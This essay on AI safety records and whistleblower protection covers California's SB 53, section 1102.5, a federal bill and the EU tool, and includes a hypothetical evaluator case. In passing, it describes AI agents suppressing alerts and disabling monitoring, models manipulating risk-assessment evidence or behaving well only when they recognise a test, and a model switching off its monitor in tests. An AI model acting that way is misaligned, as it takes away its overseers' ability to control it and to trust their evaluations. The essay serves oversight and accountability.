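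The newest difficulty is that an AI model can draft a 60-page review in minutes, and a busy officer can sign it without reading it closely. The register would then be complete, though no person had thought about the risk. METR and Redwood Research had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, so even careful investigators could not avoid some reliance on AI. Anthropic warns in its policy that highly capable models might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be able to manipulate the evidence. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

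A person should therefore read a random sample of the raw evidence and sign for it by name. Karamuk and colleagues' method would work for choosing the sample. The company first commits to the full set of transcripts, and a public source of random numbers then determines which ones she must read, so neither the company nor its models can steer her towards the harmless ones. If 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct that the AI reviewer missed, she has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of 100. The chance falls to 65% if there are ten such transcripts and 10% if there is only one. At 20 minutes per transcript, she would need about 33 hours for each assessment, which is nearly a full working week.

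## How a private record supports a whistleblower

An employee who finds that a safety record is missing or false may lose her job if she reports it. American law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct rather than danger. A legally binding process requirement helps her because it makes skipping an assessment illegal, and she can often show from dates and documents that one was skipped.

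### Two claims an employee might make

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical company. Its routine safety tests show that a new model can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to bypass, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Writing before SB 53 became law, Bullock and Arnold considered it highly uncertain whether the company's conduct was illegal. They doubted that an employee who reported it confidentially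 to the government would have any legal remedy if the company fired her.

SB 53 could help that employee today, though perhaps not because of the danger she found, since damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below California's $1 billion threshold. But if the company were a large developer and its published framework promised effective safeguards against cyberattacks, it would have broken that framework and probably lied about following it. SB 53 prohibits both, regardless of how much damage the model could do.

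The table compares the two claims under California law.

| | "The company skipped a required assessment" | "This model is dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| What she must have reasonable cause to believe | The developer violated SB 53, for example by breaking its own framework | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
| Minimum harm | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
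| Usual evidence | The framework, the date access began, the missing report | Test results and expert opinion about what the model would do elsewhere |
| How the company could answer | Produce the report | Dispute the tests, the probability or the number of victims |
| Whom the law protects | Any employee | Only employees with certain safety duties |

"Reasonable cause to believe" means that the whistleblower doesn't have to be right. Suppose an engineer finds no assessment of a model on the company's register, asks the safety team when it was done and gets no answer. She would probably have reasonable cause to believe that nobody had done the assessment, even if a signed report later turned up in a restricted folder. The second claim is harder to judge in advance. Two competent testers could look at the same results and put the chance of a disaster at 1% and at 0.01%, and neither could be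 sure how a court would view their estimate.

A developer might also complete every assessment on time, get an alarming result and carry on without breaking its framework. An employee who wants to report that can make only the second claim, and whether she is protected then depends on her job.

### What SB 53 gives safety staff

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could include a large share of a developer's staff. The theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so anyone who works on information security arguably addresses that risk. A court could instead limit the term to the few members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risk.

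Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries on internal use, is not one of these recipients. The law does not define "federal authority," and the term may not include members of Congress. SB 53 does not expressly protect a report to a journalist, even in an emergency.

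SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel that covered employees can use to make reports anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Anthropic's own channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy has some similar features.

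The monthly updates create a second record. If a company replies "under review" in June, July and August, it will have trouble claiming in September that it had never heard of the problem.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter test. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her. The Institute for Law & AI expects companies to be able to identify many anonymous reporters, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. The channel may also be run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company.

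If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. For example, if it dismissed her three weeks after a report and cited poor performance, poor reviews from before the report would help its case.

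She can also ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would make colleagues afraid to speak up. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

Her lawsuit is a much larger threat to the company than the state's own penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

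### Other staff and section 1102.5

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2026), protects employees in every job. It covers information that an employee has reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The employee may report this information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation.

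A recruiter who learned that the company had skipped an assessment could therefore report it to the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights for employees its own provisions don't cover. Section 1102.5 also protects people whose employer wrongly believes they made a report, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. Another California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a whistleblower within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut this.

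Section 1102.5 may not cover a breach of company policy alone, because a policy is neither a statute nor a government regulation. An OpenAI employee who requested a summary under the Preparedness Framework and got no answer might therefore have no protection if she reported this to the state.

The reasonable cause standard can protect a whistleblower who is mistaken about which document is binding. Before OpenAI published its separate framework for regulators in May 2026, she could reasonably have believed that California enforced the older framework. That belief would be harder to defend now.

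Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects contractors, although a contractor who has worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee. SB 53 doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluation organisations either. An assessor embedded at a developer could see more of its records than almost any engineer there, but have less protection if she reported what they showed.

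### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

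The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. An employee who won her case could get her job back and twice her lost pay.

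But the bill would do little for someone who reports a skipped assessment, because it covers violations of federal law, and the duties to assess internal models are in state law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill would not protect a researcher who reported a breach of California's framework rules. They propose that it also cover state AI laws and protect people who test models under a written agreement with the developer.

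Under the bill, an employee could still report a danger, but only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues want to delete this condition because the bill does not define the phrase, and a company could present almost any response as appropriate. If Congress keeps the condition, private records will become more important. A dated assessment that called for three safeguards, together with system settings showing that nobody installed them, would be good evidence that the company had not responded.

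Double back pay might also cover much less than an employee lost, because courts have not settled whether "back pay" includes shares she would have received had she stayed. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which equity makes up 44% to 57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Anthropic's draft bill would protect them too, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting. If a federal law removed a state duty without an equivalent replacement, employees could no longer report a breach of it.

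### European protection since August 2026

The European Union's whistleblower directive has protected reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened a reporting tool before then, but at first only confidentiality protected the people who used it.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models. Whistleblowers can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer the AI Office's questions through a secure inbox. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and states within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it should tell the whistleblower what it has done. SB 53 does not require California's Attorney General to send such replies.

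An employee needs to choose the right form. The Commission also runs a general complaints tool, which requires a name and contact details.

The directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but AIWI explains that they need a contract governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool to report her employer, but the directive wouldn't protect her from retaliation. An engineer in Dublin with an Irish contract would be much safer sending the same report.

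She would also need to connect the missing record to the Act, because the Code of Practice is voluntary. Her report would be stronger if she explained how the omission left the company unable to assess or reduce systemic risk, as the Act requires. Even then, the AI Office might begin with a private conversation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool.

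### What she may disclose or copy

Technology companies commonly make staff sign confidentiality agreements that, read literally, forbid reports to anyone outside. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now prohibits contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, and section 1102.5 prohibits employer policies that prevent any employee from reporting a violation of law. A broad agreement can still discourage people who don't know about these protections or can't afford to argue about them in court.

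Trade secrets have a separate federal rule. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an earlier guide from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

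The second condition is another reason process requirements help. If a tester sends the Attorney General part of a confidential assessment to show that the company broke its framework, she is reporting a suspected violation. But she may not have immunity if she sends the same pages only because she thinks the model is dangerous.

Immunity from a trade-secret lawsuit does not protect an employee from dismissal. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets or of the employer's communications with its lawyers. SB 53's own provisions contain no such exception, so a covered employee may be better protected than an engineer the law does not cover who discloses the same file.

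The law on copying is less certain, because the federal immunity covers disclosing a secret but does not expressly permit taking documents home. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's trade-secret claim against an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee relied on the immunity, but the judge treated it as a defence that the employee would have to support with facts. Courts tend to be more sympathetic to someone who took a few relevant pages she already had permission to read than to someone who searched restricted folders or downloaded everything.

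Legally privileged documents need even more care. The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee generally cannot waive it by handing over a lawyer's memo. Investigators may have to set the memo aside, and disputes over who read it can delay the case. The employee can usually still report the underlying facts.

A whistleblower can often avoid copying a document by writing down its title, date, version and location, so that the authorities can demand it from the company. If the company registers no fingerprints of its documents and deletes files quickly, leaving the only copy with the company is riskier, and she should see a lawyer before deciding whether to copy the document.

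### A failed test that the summary left out

Suppose the company that makes the hypothetical Model K is a large frontier developer in California. Its framework sets a limit for each safety test. If a model exceeds a limit, the company promises to add a safeguard and repeat the test before more than fifty engineers can use that version.

Joan Becker, an evaluator employed by the company, tests whether version 5 can switch off the software that monitors it. The limit is two successes in 100 attempts. On 20 May 2027 the model succeeds 11 times. The safety team includes her result in its full report on 28 May, and the fifty-first engineer gets access on 7 June without a repeat test. On 30 June the company sends its quarterly summary to the state. Ana Ruiz, the head of the safety team, gives the testers a copy, and Becker reads in it that version 5 "stayed within our limits in every test".

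| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test log, 20 May, with a fingerprint registered that day | The recorded result was 11 successes, and nobody has changed the file since | Whether the test was sound |
| Full report, 28 May | The people who signed it had the result | Whether they believed it |
| Account history, 7 June | Wider use began before a repeat test | Whether anybody had approved an exception |
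| Message from Ruiz, 29 June: "Leave out 14, the setup was broken" | Ruiz omitted Becker's test on purpose | Whether the setup was broken |
| Summary, 30 June | The company told the state that every test was within the limits | Who else knew this was wrong |

Becker can report two suspected violations of SB 53 without having to argue that version 5 could kill anyone. The company appears to have broken its framework by widening access without repeating the test, and to have made a false statement to the state.

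Her second claim depends on the sentence about "every test". If the summary had said only that the company had assessed version 5 and judged the risk acceptable, she would have had to argue that leaving out her test made that statement materially misleading. SB 53 does not require a summary to list tests. The claim about wider access would be just as strong.

On 2 July Becker emails Ruiz to ask why the summary contradicts the log. Ruiz has authority over her, so the law protects an email that reports a suspected violation. After six days without an answer, Becker uses the anonymous channel, citing the documents by title and date. The first monthly update, on 8 August, states that the matter is under review.

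She then hires a lawyer, and on 16 August they write in confidence to the Attorney General and to the Office of Emergency Services, which already has the summary. They enclose the framework, the summary and one page of the log. They leave out the rest of the assessment, the model's code and a memo from the company's lawyers. The Attorney General can subpoena the full report and ask Ruiz about her message under oath.

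Becker could not safely take the same evidence to a newspaper. An outside assessor working on site might not be a safe choice either, because SB 53 lists authorities, her superiors and certain fellow employees as recipients, but not contractors.

The company's best defence would be that the test was faulty, perhaps because somebody had accidentally given the model an administrator's password. A note about the password written before 30 June would help the company rely on SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The same note written after Becker's email would be much less convincing. The company would still have to explain why its summary referred to every test and why it had not repeated this one.

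On 10 September the company dismisses Becker, calling it a reorganisation. This is 25 days after she wrote to the Attorney General, but the company may not have known about that letter. Her email of 2 July is better evidence because it shows that Ruiz knew of her complaint. Using only the anonymous channel would have made Becker harder to identify, but it would also have made retaliation harder to prove.

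Much else could go wrong. Only two people ran the test, so reporting anonymously would have done little to hide her identity. The company might delete the logs before the subpoena arrives. If Becker worked for a contractor, she would probably have no claim under SB 53 or section 1102.5. If she were in the country on a work visa, she could also lose the right to stay if she were dismissed, a problem that Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to address. And the Attorney General might decide that his office lacks the expertise to judge a dispute about a broken test.

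### The cases so far

No public AI whistleblower case from 2025 or 2026 appears to have depended on a legally required safety record. Zatko's disclosures about Twitter and Baig's lawsuit against Meta relied partly on internal documents, but these cases concerned security and privacy.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The public cannot tell who is right. Knowing whether the first discrimination complaint came before or after her first written objection would help, but would probably not settle the matter.

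By September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer in a letter to Senate leaders, without naming any. More details may come from California, where the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year from 2027 about the reports he has reviewed from covered employees.

### Whether companies will write less

A company that knows its documents may reach the Attorney General has a reason to write fewer or blander ones. Employees would then have less to report, despite having more legal protection. Device makers raised a similar concern about inspectors reading their audits, but here the company's own employees would pass on the contents.

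A process requirement limits a company's ability to avoid leaving a revealing record, because a company that writes nothing has already broken the requirement. If the framework calls for a signed report that lists each planned test, its limit and its result, the company has little room for bland language. This works only if the framework is that specific, which SB 53 doesn't require.

SB 53 also gives a company reasons to keep good records. A company that dismisses a whistleblower must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, which is difficult without documents from before her report. An executive who made a mistaken statement will want to show what she had read when she made it. The Institute for Law & AI adds that developers have a reason to tell staff about incidents already reported to the state, because an employee who doesn't know might report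 one to the Attorney General as concealed.

These incentives do more to encourage recording facts than recording speculation. A tester might suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. She might leave this out of a report that prosecutors could read, because she can't prove it and a lawyer could make it sound like an admission, even if it would have been the most useful sentence in the assessment. A developer could keep a separate place for tentative concerns and promise not to punish wrong guesses, but it could not promise that the notes would stay out of court.
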